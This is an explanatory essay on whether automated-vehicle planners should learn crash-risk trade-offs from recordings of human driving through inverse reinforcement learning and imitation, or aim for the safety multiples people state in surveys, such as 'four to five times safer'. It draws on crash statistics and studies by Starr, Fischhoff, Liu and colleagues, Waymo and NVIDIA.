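# Should Automated Vehicles Drive as People Drive or as Safely as People Say They Want?

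## Two kinds of evidence about how safely a car should drive

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software steers, accelerates and brakes for all or part of a trip. Usually, one part of the software uses camera, radar and laser readings to detect nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and another estimates where they will go. A third part, the planner, chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds and updates them every fraction of a second as conditions change. Some newer systems do all this with a single trained network, but the network still has to choose one manoeuvre.

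An automated vehicle's planner usually chooses between possible manoeuvres with a cost function, a formula that scores each one so that the planner can pick the lowest. Many researchers use a reward function instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. To decide how much weight the formula should give to danger, engineers can look at recordings of how people drive or surveys of how safe people say automated vehicles should be, but the two give different answers.

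### One left turn

Take a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right. A gap of about five seconds is coming up. After another ten seconds the road will be clear. A very simple cost function for this choice counts only delay and collisions:

$$\text{cost} = \text{delay in seconds} + W \times \text{probability of a crash}$$

Here $W$ is the crash weight, the penalty for a collision, measured in seconds of delay. Real cost functions add terms for comfort and progress, and they penalise scraping a bumper less than hitting a pedestrian.

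Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning into the five-second gap carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and that waiting ten seconds cuts the chance to one in ten million. If $W$ is the crash weight in seconds of delay, the penalty for turning now is $W \times 10^{-6}$ and the penalty for waiting is $10 + W \times 10^{-7}$. The two are equal when $W$ is about 11 million seconds, or roughly 129 days of delay, and a planner waits if its crash weight is larger than that. An infinite weight would not solve the problem, because even a clear road carries some small chance of a crash, so the car would never turn.

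A recording of a human driver at the same junction is called a demonstration when a system learns from it. If the driver takes the five-second gap, and if the driver judged the two chances as the formula does, then the driver acted as though a crash were less bad than 11 million seconds of delay. This inference gives a revealed preference, which is what people's actual choices imply that they value. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same with many recordings, inferring the cost function that would make the observed behaviour look like a good choice. But the inference depends heavily on how the driver judged the chances. A driver who misjudged the speed of the oncoming car, or who was glancing at a phone, leaves much the same recording as one who weighed the risk and accepted it.

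A stated preference, which risk researchers also call an expressed preference, is what people say they want when asked. For automated vehicles, the answer often takes the form of a safety multiple, which is how many times lower the vehicle's crash or death rate is than human drivers' rate. For instance, the Chinese and South Korean respondents in Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* implicitly wanted a multiple of four to five for deaths.

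### Starr and the accident record

People disagreed about these two kinds of evidence long before automated vehicles. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr published an article in *Science* on how a society might decide whether a technology is safe enough. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed that society has arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any established activity. Anyone who accepts this can infer the acceptable level of risk from accident statistics. Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a number of activities and plotted one against the other.

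Starr found that people seemed willing to bear roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from imposed ones offering the same benefit. The risk they bore rose with about the cube of the benefit. They also seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. Starr put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, alongside commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. That classification suits people who have no other way of getting to work better than it suits people driving for pleasure.

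Liu and colleagues apply Starr's assumption to automated cars. Because these vehicles promise more benefits than ordinary cars, the assumption implies that they become acceptable once they are as safe as human drivers are now, which would be a safety multiple of one.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data in *Revealed Preferences*. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit rather than the cube. For involuntary activities, they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, and the three remaining points gave roughly a sixth power. The two refitted curves crossed, so there was no fixed thousandfold gap between them. Changing a single assumption could also move a point a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but a different, defensible method gave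 about $100. Otway and Cohen rejected the exact ratio but still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it.

Their more general objection is that accident statistics record the risk people actually ran, while people choose according to the risk they perceive, often on poor information. The statistics also don't distinguish a risk that people judged worth taking from one they put up with because nobody offered them anything better. This is the best-known weakness of revealed preference, and it also applies to a recording of a driver making a left turn.

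### Fischhoff and colleagues ask people

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so in 1978 they put the question to people directly. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns, nuclear power and motor vehicles.

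Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online with 83 American participants, keeping the instructions as close to the original as they could. Participants read that zero risk would be ideal, but that a level of risk is acceptable if it is good enough, meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. One example was lower speed limits, which make cars safer but have drawbacks. For each item, participants chose between "could be riskier", "presently acceptable" and "too risky". Those who chose "too risky" then filled in how many times safer the activity would have to be.

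The half of the participants who had first rated the risks of all 30 items wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, while the half who had first rated the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. With groups this small, chance may explain some of the difference. By the same measure, both groups thought commercial aviation could be slightly riskier than it was. Participants were rating ordinary cars driven by people, so the demand for much safer driving predates any question about software.

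Asking people in this way assumes that they have an answer. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a book chapter on measuring values, calls it "an article of faith" among researchers that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out. The best-known weakness of stated preference is that people's opinions on unfamiliar matters may be half-formed, so small changes in the wording or order of the questions change their answers. Answers about cars are also hard to interpret because respondents in 1978 were told that safety involves a trade-off, but not how large it was. We therefore don't know how many extra minutes a day someone who asked for driving to be eight times safer would accept.

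The surveys supported part of Starr's account. Slovic and colleagues report that people tolerate higher risks from activities they see as highly beneficial. But voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Respondents also thought current risks were too high for most activities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already found the best balance.

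In South Korea, Liu and colleagues found that half their respondents would accept a risk of death from human-driven traffic of about 1 in 100,000 per person per year. The actual risk was 8.5 in 100,000, and South Koreans went on using cars. The acceptable risk is therefore 8.5 in 100,000 by Starr's reasoning, but 1 in 100,000 by the 1978 approach. Liu and colleagues think people tolerate more danger than they would call acceptable because they need the benefits of cars.

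### Crash rates and gaps

The two kinds of evidence come in different units, which makes it hard to choose between them. The survey evidence is about rates. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether risks such as one person in every 10,000 dying in road crashes each year were acceptable. They did not ask whether a five-second gap was acceptable.

Crash rates per distance are very small. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, counted 39,254 deaths over 3.29 trillion miles of driving in 2024 (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024*, 2026). The figures below come from that document, with distances converted.

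| United States, 2024 | Per 100 million miles | Per 100 million km | One for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.19 | 0.74 | 84 million miles |
| People injured | 74 | 46 | 1.4 million miles |
| Police-reported crashes | 188 | 117 | 530,000 miles |

A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 8,400 years to cover the average distance driven per death. The table's crash rate understates the chance per mile that a particular car will be in a crash, because it leaves out crashes not reported to the police and counts a two-car collision once while counting both cars' miles.

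Human drivers' fatality rate also changes over time, so a safety target set as a multiple of it changes too. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021, a projected 1.10 for 2025, and a projected 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, when the rate is usually low. "Five times safer than human drivers" therefore meant about 0.28 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 0.22 in 2025, even if people's stated preference stayed the same.

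A demonstration has no rate in it. It contains a gap, a speed, a moment of braking. A thousand hours of driving at 30 miles an hour comes to 30,000 miles, in which one would expect about a twentieth of one police-reported crash. The connection between the two units runs through a sum:

$$R = \sum_m n_m \, p_m(g_m, a)$$

$R$ is the number of crashes per million miles. For each kind of manoeuvre $m$, $n_m$ is how often it comes up in a million miles, and $p_m$ is the chance that it ends in a crash. That chance depends on the driver's choice $g_m$, such as the gap accepted or the speed, and on how well the driver sees and attends, $a$. It also depends on what other road users do, which the formula leaves out for simplicity.

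The left turn described earlier has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. If a car accepts such a gap once every ten miles, those turns add 0.1 crashes per million miles, against a national total of about 1.9. If it accepts one every mile, they add one crash per million miles, more than half of that total. A recording of a single turn looks the same in both cases because the choice at the junction is identical.

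The term $a$ causes more trouble. If a planner copies the human gap exactly but its perception detects the oncoming car half a second later than an attentive person would, the gap is more dangerous than it would be for that person. If its perception is good, the same gap is safer, possibly by a lot, because software never drinks or dozes. NHTSA attributes 30 percent of American road deaths in 2024 to crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. So a vehicle could in principle reach the four-to-five-times multiple while taking the same gaps as people, and another could take very timid gaps and miss the multiple because its perception is poor. Neither a demanded crash rate nor a crash weight learned from demonstrations determines the other unless the rest of the sum is known.

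### Four candidate targets

Proposals for what the planner should aim at fall into four groups. The first is to drive as people drive, by inferring from demonstrations the trade-off that human drivers make and giving it to the planner. The second is to meet the crash rate that people ask for in surveys, through any mixture of better perception and more cautious manoeuvres. The third is to drive as passengers want to be driven. Ride studies suggest that many people want larger gaps, lower speeds and earlier braking than they choose when driving themselves. The fourth is to have a public body set the standard on behalf of everyone on the road, including pedestrians, who never agreed to the ride. It could, for example, require the vehicle to do at least as well as a reference driver, a model of a competent and attentive human.

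## The case for learning from how people drive

Someone who writes a planner's cost function by hand has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth one hard brake, how much more room a cyclist needs at 40 miles an hour than at 20, and how long to wait behind a stopped van before crossing the centre line. Drivers make these decisions all day, but few could put numbers on the trade-offs involved. The main argument for learning from demonstrations is that recordings of driving contain those trade-offs, which no rulebook specifies.

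*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists speed profiles, comfort and attitudes to risk among the nuances that engineers struggle to specify. For *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, an English town. Conventional planners add a margin around every obstacle, so they may treat the gap between two close bollards as impassable. A planner trained on people driving between the bollards can learn that the cart fits.

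Drivers also bear the consequences of their choices. The driver who lets the five-second gap go by at the left turn loses ten seconds, while the people who told researchers that driving should be five or eight times safer lost nothing by saying so. Drivers make this kind of choice thousands of times and soon feel some of the results, such as a hard brake, a horn or a late arrival. Recordings of driving are therefore strong evidence of how people weigh time against comfort and closeness to other vehicles. They are weaker evidence of how people weigh crash risk, because almost none of the gaps drivers accept lead to a crash, and drivers may misjudge the odds.

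Another argument for human-like driving, made by Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, is that it makes an automated vehicle predictable and puts its passengers and other road users at ease. A car that brakes when other drivers would take the gap surprises the driver behind. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a review of the industry's move to single-network systems, likewise credit imitation with producing natural lane positions and merges that other drivers expect.

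This is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. They measured how closely their planner's trajectories matched those of drivers on Beijing motorways, not how other drivers reacted. The argument is also a better reason to copy human patterns of driving than human levels of risk. A car that always leaves a gap half a second longer than the average driver does is still well within the range of behaviour people meet every day.

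### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A recording shows what a driver did but not the cost function behind it, and many cost functions fit the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero cost to every manoeuvre, for instance, fits any behaviour because it makes every choice equally good. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, is a popular way to choose among these functions. Huang and colleagues' planner illustrates the method.

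The planner first generates candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at each point along it. Huang and colleagues combine ten target speeds, from a full stop to the speed limit, with staying in lane or moving one lane to the left or right. This gives 10 to 30 candidates, each five seconds long.

It then describes each candidate with a few numbers, called features. Huang and colleagues use seven. One measures how far the speed is from the limit. Three measure discomfort: the strongest acceleration or braking, the strongest sideways acceleration, and the greatest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Two measure closeness to the car ahead and to cars alongside. The last counts the moments at which the vehicle would overlap another road user's predicted position.

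Engineers choose the shape of these features, which affects how the planner behaves. For example, closeness to the car ahead is $e^{-h^2}$, where $h$ is the smallest time gap in seconds. That comes to 0.37 for a one-second gap and 0.02 for a two-second gap. Beyond two seconds, the planner barely distinguishes one gap from another unless the weight on closeness is very large.

The cost of a trajectory $\zeta$ is the sum of its features $f_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

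$$c(\zeta) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\zeta)$$

The method assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose cheap trajectories. The probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to $e^{-c}$:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{-c(\zeta)}}{\sum_j e^{-c(\zeta_j)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate trajectories. Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely, so the model allows for drivers who sometimes pick a worse option. Of all the ways to assign probabilities that reproduce the drivers' average features, this one has the highest entropy (the probabilities are as spread out as possible), so it adds the fewest assumptions about what drivers prefer.

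Fitting means finding the weights that give the highest probability to what the drivers actually did. A computer starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts each of them repeatedly, in the direction given by

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\zeta^*)}{\partial w_i} = \sum_j P(\zeta_j) f_i(\zeta_j) - f_i(\zeta^*)$$

where $\zeta^*$ is the candidate nearest to the driver's recorded path. The sum is the model's average for feature $i$, and the last term is the driver's own value. If the model runs closer to other cars than the drivers did, the weight on closeness goes up. The adjustment stops when the model's average for every feature, taken over all the recordings, equals the drivers' average.

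Xu and colleagues point out that a model can match a driver's averages without matching the driver's trajectories. A model that tailgates half the time and hangs far back the other half could have the same average closeness as a driver who keeps a steady distance. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted their weights instead by minimising the expected distance between the planned trajectory and the human one in each situation.

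### The price of a tighter gap

In an invented example, drivers at a junction can choose between two gaps in the traffic. Taking the gap that is 1.5 seconds shorter saves four seconds, and drivers take it 70% of the time.

Let delay cost 1 per second, and let $w$ be the cost of the extra closeness. The wider gap then costs 4 and the tighter gap costs $w$, so the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \frac{e^{-w}}{e^{-4}} = e^{4-w}$$

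Taking logarithms gives $4 - w = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so $w$ is about 3.15. These drivers act as if the tighter gap carried a penalty of about 3.2 seconds. The fitting rule gives the same value. With $w$ at zero, the model would take the tighter gap 98% of the time, and the rule raises $w$ until that share falls to the drivers' 70%.

The result assumes that a second costs exactly 1. If a second cost 0.5, the same 70% would give a $w$ of about 1.15, which is worth only 2.3 seconds. Researchers can tell these apart by recording a choice in which the tighter gap saves two seconds instead of four. A cost of 1 per second predicts that 24% of drivers will take that gap, while a cost of 0.5 predicts 46%.

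However well researchers measure it, this trade-off shows how much drivers dislike tight gaps, which doesn't by itself show how much weight they give to avoiding crashes. Drivers dislike tight gaps partly because they have to accelerate hard, because the oncoming driver may have to brake, or because a passenger may complain. Even if the whole 3.15 seconds reflected fear of a crash, the weight it implied would depend on how much the tighter gap raises the chance of one.

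| Extra chance of a crash in the tighter gap | Implied crash weight, in delay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 36 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about a year |

The same recordings fit every row, so engineers who want a crash weight have to get either the crash probabilities or the weight itself from another source.

### Copying actions without a cost function

Direct imitation, also known as behavioural cloning, skips the cost function. A network learns to output what the driver did from what the driver could see. In scenes like the one at the junction, it would learn to take the tighter gap about 70% of the time, but no part of the network would correspond to $w$.

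This saves engineers from choosing features, and the network can pick up distinctions that nobody thought to measure. But it learns only along the paths that people drove, and Wulfmeier and colleagues note that such a system makes large errors once it strays from them. A cost function can still score a situation that no driver got into, provided the features still make sense there.

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how far each planned position was from the human driver's after five seconds. The best of their planner's three most likely plans was 2.78 metres away, compared with 5.66 metres for a network that directly output a target speed and a lane decision. This comparison favours the planner, because the network offered only one plan. A second network, which scored the same candidates as the planner but without an explicit formula, did almost as well, at 2.91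 metres.

An explicit cost function offers an advantage in control more than in accuracy. If engineers think the penalty for closeness is too low, they can raise it without changing the weights on comfort or speed. To make a purely imitative network more cautious, engineers have to change its training data or add another stage of training.

### Learned against hand-tuned cost functions

Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, tested the method on a Volkswagen prototype. Their planner generated about 4,000 candidate trajectories at each step and scored them on 12 features, including speed, jerk and distance from kerbs and the lane centre. An expert tuned one set of feature weights for general driving. The researchers learned other sets from a person's driving, separately for straight and curved roads. They then measured how far the planner's choices were from the path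 a person drove on test stretches.

Learning that started from the expert's weights cut the mean distance by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves, though the learned weights had the advantage of being specialised for one type of road. Learning that started from random weights cut the distance by 73% and 43% relative to those weights, which suggests that the method can work without an expert's first guess. But Rosbach and colleagues recorded in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, so the learned weights contain no information about gaps in traffic. They also used these weights for driving style and handled safety through separate constraints on the planner.

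Huang and colleagues did include traffic. They took city scenes from a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo and trained a network to predict how other road users would respond to each candidate trajectory. They learned their weights from about 10,600 situations and tested them on 2,246 more. The learned weights matched the human choice considerably better than weights an expert had set by hand. But the test only replayed recordings. The planner never controlled a car, even in simulation, so the experiment could not show whether it would crash more or less often.

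Both experiments scored a cost function by how closely it matched human driving, so a hand-tuned planner that left larger gaps than people do would score worse even if it crashed less. The results show that inverse reinforcement learning recovers human trade-offs better than an expert's hand-tuning does, but not whether those trade-offs are the right ones.

Learning can also reveal considerations that engineers left out. In their Beijing data, Xu and colleagues found that a model based only on comfort, efficiency and safety correctly predicted whether a driver would stay in lane, move left or move right in 70% of test cases. Adding a learned term for the driver's wish to change lanes raised this to 86%.

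Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, looked for courtesy in 153 left lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes and tested both on the other 53. The first had features for speed, comfort, closeness and progress towards the new lane, and the second added a courtesy feature, which measured how much worse off the manoeuvre left another driver. With courtesy included, the planned trajectories came much closer to the real ones and left more room for the car behind. Both cost functions were learned, so the comparison is evidence about what drivers care about, not about whether learning works better than hand-tuning.

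The same experiment shows how much the learned weights depend on the list of features. With the weight on reaching the new lane fixed at 1, adding courtesy cut the speed weight from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the closeness weight from 4.4 to 6.5, even though the drivers and their lane changes were the same. A learned weight therefore partly reflects the engineers' choice of features, not only what people think closeness is worth. Sun and colleagues warn that inverse reinforcement learning may yield a good model of human drivers that is still not what a car should optimise.

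### What recent systems take from driving logs

By 2025 developers were training large networks on far more driving than these experiments used. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles. Its network learns to predict the next movements of the automated vehicle and the road users around it. To plan, the network generates 128 possible trajectories and picks one that lies close to the others, with an adjustable bonus for making progress.

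Human driving is the standard throughout that study. The researchers tuned the progress bonus so that all their networks were about equally assertive relative to manual driving. In simulation, a network failed a scenario if it caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less far than the human driver had. A planner that hung back for safety would therefore fail scenarios. These criteria were for comparing networks in research and were not Waymo's safety standard for its robotaxis, but they almost perfectly match the view that a car should drive as people drive.

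Other developers use human driving as a starting point. NVIDIA, the chip maker, trained the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. The dataset, including the test data, totals 80,000 hours. The model first learned to imitate human driving and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out trajectories and is adjusted towards those that score well. One part of the score rewards closeness to the human path and penalises collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration. Human driving still shapes the result, but the collision penalty does not come from the recordings. According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), NVIDIA trained its later Alpamayo 2 on roughly 115,000 hours.

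The system in *AXE* (2026), built for a simulated-driving challenge, follows a similar order. It first learns to imitate recorded trajectories by scoring 8,192 candidates, then practises in a simulator, where a collision or leaving the road ends the run. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this two-stage approach as common. They say imitation produces a competent and natural-feeling driver, and reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations makes it safer.

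A driving log also shows only one trajectory per scene and includes no scores for the alternatives, so inverse reinforcement learning has to fill that gap with assumptions. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) instead uses an automatic evaluator to grade up to 64 candidate trajectories in each scene. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo had expert raters score three possible trajectories from 0 to 10 at critical moments in rare situations, such as a scooter falling in the vehicle's path. The benchmark judges a planner by these ratings rather than by its distance from what the driver did. The raters faced none of the delay or danger themselves, so their ratings are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones.

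*DriveZero* (2026) is the clearest exception to the reliance on human driving. Its driving policy learns from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, and a camera-based system then learns from those simulated drives instead of human trajectories. The developers still built the simulated worlds from real driving logs. But if such systems drive well, competent driving no longer requires human demonstrations, and the case for imitation would then depend on human driving being a good guide to what people want and expect.

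### Choosing whose driving to copy

People speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and a planner that learns from them may do the same. Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that imitation tends to reproduce human-level performance and human biases. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning partly addresses this by treating an occasional bad choice as a low-probability event rather than what the driver prefers. But it does not correct bad habits that most drivers share. If nearly everyone follows too closely, the learned penalty for doing so will be too low.

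Those who favour learning from people reply that developers can choose good drivers, and several already try to. Baniodeh and colleagues took the vehicle's own trajectories only from manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, as a quality measure. Huang and colleagues learned their weights only from the recording vehicle's own tracks, reasoning that these contain no aggressive or unsafe driving. In *Alpamayo-R1*, human labellers discarded clips that showed illegal or unsafe behaviour.

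Most of the evidence that selection works comes from outside driving. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, ranked demonstrations of robot manipulation by how smooth the movements were. Training on the smoothest ones raised success by 16% on a simulated benchmark, using a sixth of the data, and by 20% on real robots, using half the data. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that robots did better after training on filtered demonstrations than on mixed ones. Selection therefore probably improves skill. But a robot arm that fumbles an object fails at once, whereas a driver can follow too closely for years, and very smoothly, without crashing.

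The closest evidence from driving is about which scenes to learn from. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Bronstein and colleagues, who trained a planner on a tenth of a dataset, chosen for the difficulty of its scenes. It performed as well as a planner trained on the whole dataset and had significantly fewer collisions. That is encouraging, but the experiment selected difficult scenes rather than careful drivers. Training the same planner on safer drivers and on average ones, then comparing how often each version crashes, would settle the question, but none of these experiments did that.

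Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles driven by surrounding road users were as useful as two or three miles driven by their safety drivers for training a network to predict the automated vehicle's movements. This doesn't show that ordinary drivers are less safe, because the study didn't measure how safely the network drove, and because the vehicle records its own movements more accurately than it can observe anyone else's.

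Safe drivers are hard to identify. At the national rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash only once in several decades, so a few years without one is weak evidence that the person drives safely. Developers have to rely on substitutes for crash records, such as smoothness, professional training or the judgement of people watching clips of the driving.

Choosing which drivers to learn from also changes what the demonstrations are evidence of. Suppose the 70% at the junction comes from two equal groups of drivers, one taking the tighter gap 90% of the time and the other 50%. By the same calculation as before, the bolder group treats closeness as equivalent to losing 1.8 seconds, and the more cautious group treats it as equivalent to losing 4. Learning from everybody gives 3.2 seconds, and learning from only the cautious group gives 4. A developer may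 well be right to pick the cautious group, but the developer has then decided how cautious the car should be, and the recordings supply only the details.

Using professional drivers especially weakens the argument based on what drivers give up when they choose how to drive. A commuter who waits for a wider gap loses some of the evening, but a safety driver who does the same is at work, following the developer's instructions, and loses nothing.

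## The case for the crash rate people ask for

Recordings of human driving can show how much risk people accept from their own driving, but not how much they would accept from software that drives for them. Until most people choose between driverless and ordinary cars every day, the most direct way to find out is to ask. Liu, Wang and Vincent used surveys for this reason, and because a formal cost-benefit analysis would have needed data on self-driving vehicles that nobody had.

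### Why the public's answer should count

People want more protection from risks that are new to them or out of their control. A driver who takes a tight gap can watch the oncoming car and brake, while a passenger in an automated car has to trust that the planner judged the gap correctly. Liu, Wang and Vincent therefore expect people to hold self-driving to a higher standard than driving. If they are right, a planner that copies the risks drivers take for themselves exposes passengers to more risk than they would accept.

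This argument doesn't work for pedestrians, who have no control over human drivers either. Some may prefer automated vehicles. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. The case for asking pedestrians is about consent, because they bear some of the risk without getting a ride. A survey of the public includes them. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 4,860 people in Britain as citizens rather than customers, and 66% said self-driving vehicles should arrive only with the support of a clear majority.

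Ignoring the public could also mean more deaths, because a safer car saves lives only when people let it drive. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, warn that early crashes could create a reluctance that is hard to undo. In American Automobile Association surveys, the share of Americans who said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the surveys, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a Tesla driver died in California.

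Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that deploying cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting. Liu, Wang and Vincent concede that a strict safety requirement could keep the cars from getting the road experience they need to meet it.

### How researchers arrived at "four to five times"

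The best-known survey figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Liu, Yang and Xu asked separate groups about human-driven and self-driving vehicles and worked out a safety multiple from the difference between the groups' answers, rather than asking anyone for one directly.

Their 499 respondents were residents of Tianjin, China, approached in places such as parks and shopping malls. The researchers randomly assigned 239 to answer about human-driven vehicles and 260 about self-driving ones. Both groups first read statistics on road deaths. The self-driving group also read a description of the vehicles and was told to assume they would handle everyday transport in future.

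Each person then rated a series of yearly risks of dying on the road, from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

Finally, the researchers fitted a line for each group, relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency. For deaths, the two lines were

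$$A_{\text{human}} = -0.535 - 0.079 \ln X$$

$$A_{\text{self-driving}} = -0.539 - 0.072 \ln X$$

where $A$ is the share of people who accept the risk and $X$ is the yearly number of deaths per person. With these lines, one can start from a share of people and find the risk that this share accepts. Half the human-driven group accepted about 2.1 deaths per million people per year, and half the self-driving group accepted about 0.5. Dividing one by the other gives 4.3. (The rounded coefficients above give a slightly lower ratio.)

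Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea with 549 people. They found similar ratios for deaths, but the ratios in both surveys depend on how many people the car has to satisfy.

| Share who accept the risk | Ratio, China | Ratio, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Average, 30% to 80% | 4.7 | 5.5 |

"Four to five times as safe" therefore describes the middle of the population. For four in five people to accept the car as readily as they accept human driving, it would need to be about six to nine times as safe.

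Driving $k$ times as safely avoids a share $1 - 1/k$ of deaths, so driving four to five times as safely means 75 to 80% fewer deaths. If American roads had been that much safer in 2024, about 7,900 to 9,800 people would have died instead of 39,254. Each equal increase in $k$ saves fewer lives than the last. Going from five to ten times as safe, for example, raises the share of deaths avoided from 80% to 90%.

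The four-to-five-times ratio compares two risks that people said they would accept. The risk that half the Chinese respondents accepted from self-driving vehicles was hundreds of times lower than the actual death rate. Liu, Yang and Xu treat the hundredfold improvement as "broadly acceptable" and the four-to-five-times improvement as only tolerable. Anyone who wants to adopt the rate that people ask for has to choose between these two readings. Others have taken up the four-to-five-times figure. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, an engineering paper, cites it in setting out how much safety society requires.

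### How firm the number is

The size of the multiple depends heavily on how strongly people respond to differences between small risks. About 40% of the self-driving group accepted the risk that half the Chinese human-driven group accepted, a gap of only ten percentage points. But each tenfold cut in risk raised acceptance by only about 17 points, so closing the gap takes roughly a fourfold cut. If respondents had been twice as sensitive to these differences, the same gap would have given a multiple of about two.

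Most people find it hard to tell one in 100,000 from one in a million. A respondent who sees both as "very rare" will give them similar ratings, which flattens the line relating ratings to risk and inflates the estimate of how many times safer automated vehicles must be. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that poor numeracy could have affected the results. So the surveys are good evidence that people accept less risk from automated vehicles than from human drivers, but weaker evidence that they accept four to five times less.

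How much safer people want automated vehicles to be also varies with the harm. For crashes that only damage property, the average ratio was 3.5 in both South Korea and China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Most police-reported crashes in the United States injure nobody, so 3.5 is the most suitable ratio for them. Dividing the national rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles by 3.5 gives a rate of about 0.54.

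With the invented odds used earlier for the left turn, a car that takes the five-second gap once every ten miles adds 0.1 crashes per million miles, which is about a twentieth of the present total but nearly a fifth of the new limit. If the car waits for a clear road each time, it uses about 2% of the limit. A developer with this target would set the crash weight from the target rather than from recordings, raising it until the estimated crashes from all manoeuvres fitted under the limit.

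### Equal safety, less acceptance

In three further studies, Liu, Wang and Vincent looked at why people accept less risk from self-driving cars than from human drivers. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi. Half read about a human driver with the average safety of all human drivers, and half about a self-driving car that was equally safe. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.4 for the human driver and 4.7 for the self-driving car.

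This comparison weakens the argument from control, because a taxi passenger isn't driving in either case. It also suggests that pride in one's own driving can't be the whole explanation, since 207 of the students had no driving experience. The students feared the self-driving car more and trusted it less, but only the difference in trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk. However, the researchers measured trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the result doesn't establish which caused the other.

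The researchers repeated the study with 273 South Korean students and then gave another 120 South Koreans a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
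| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

When an automated vehicle was five times as safe as a human driver, people accepted its risk as readily as the driver's. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for their multiple, but they tested none between one and five, so twice as safe might have been enough. People were still clearly more afraid of the automated vehicle. They were also about half a point less willing to ride in it, though a difference that size could be due to chance in a group this small.

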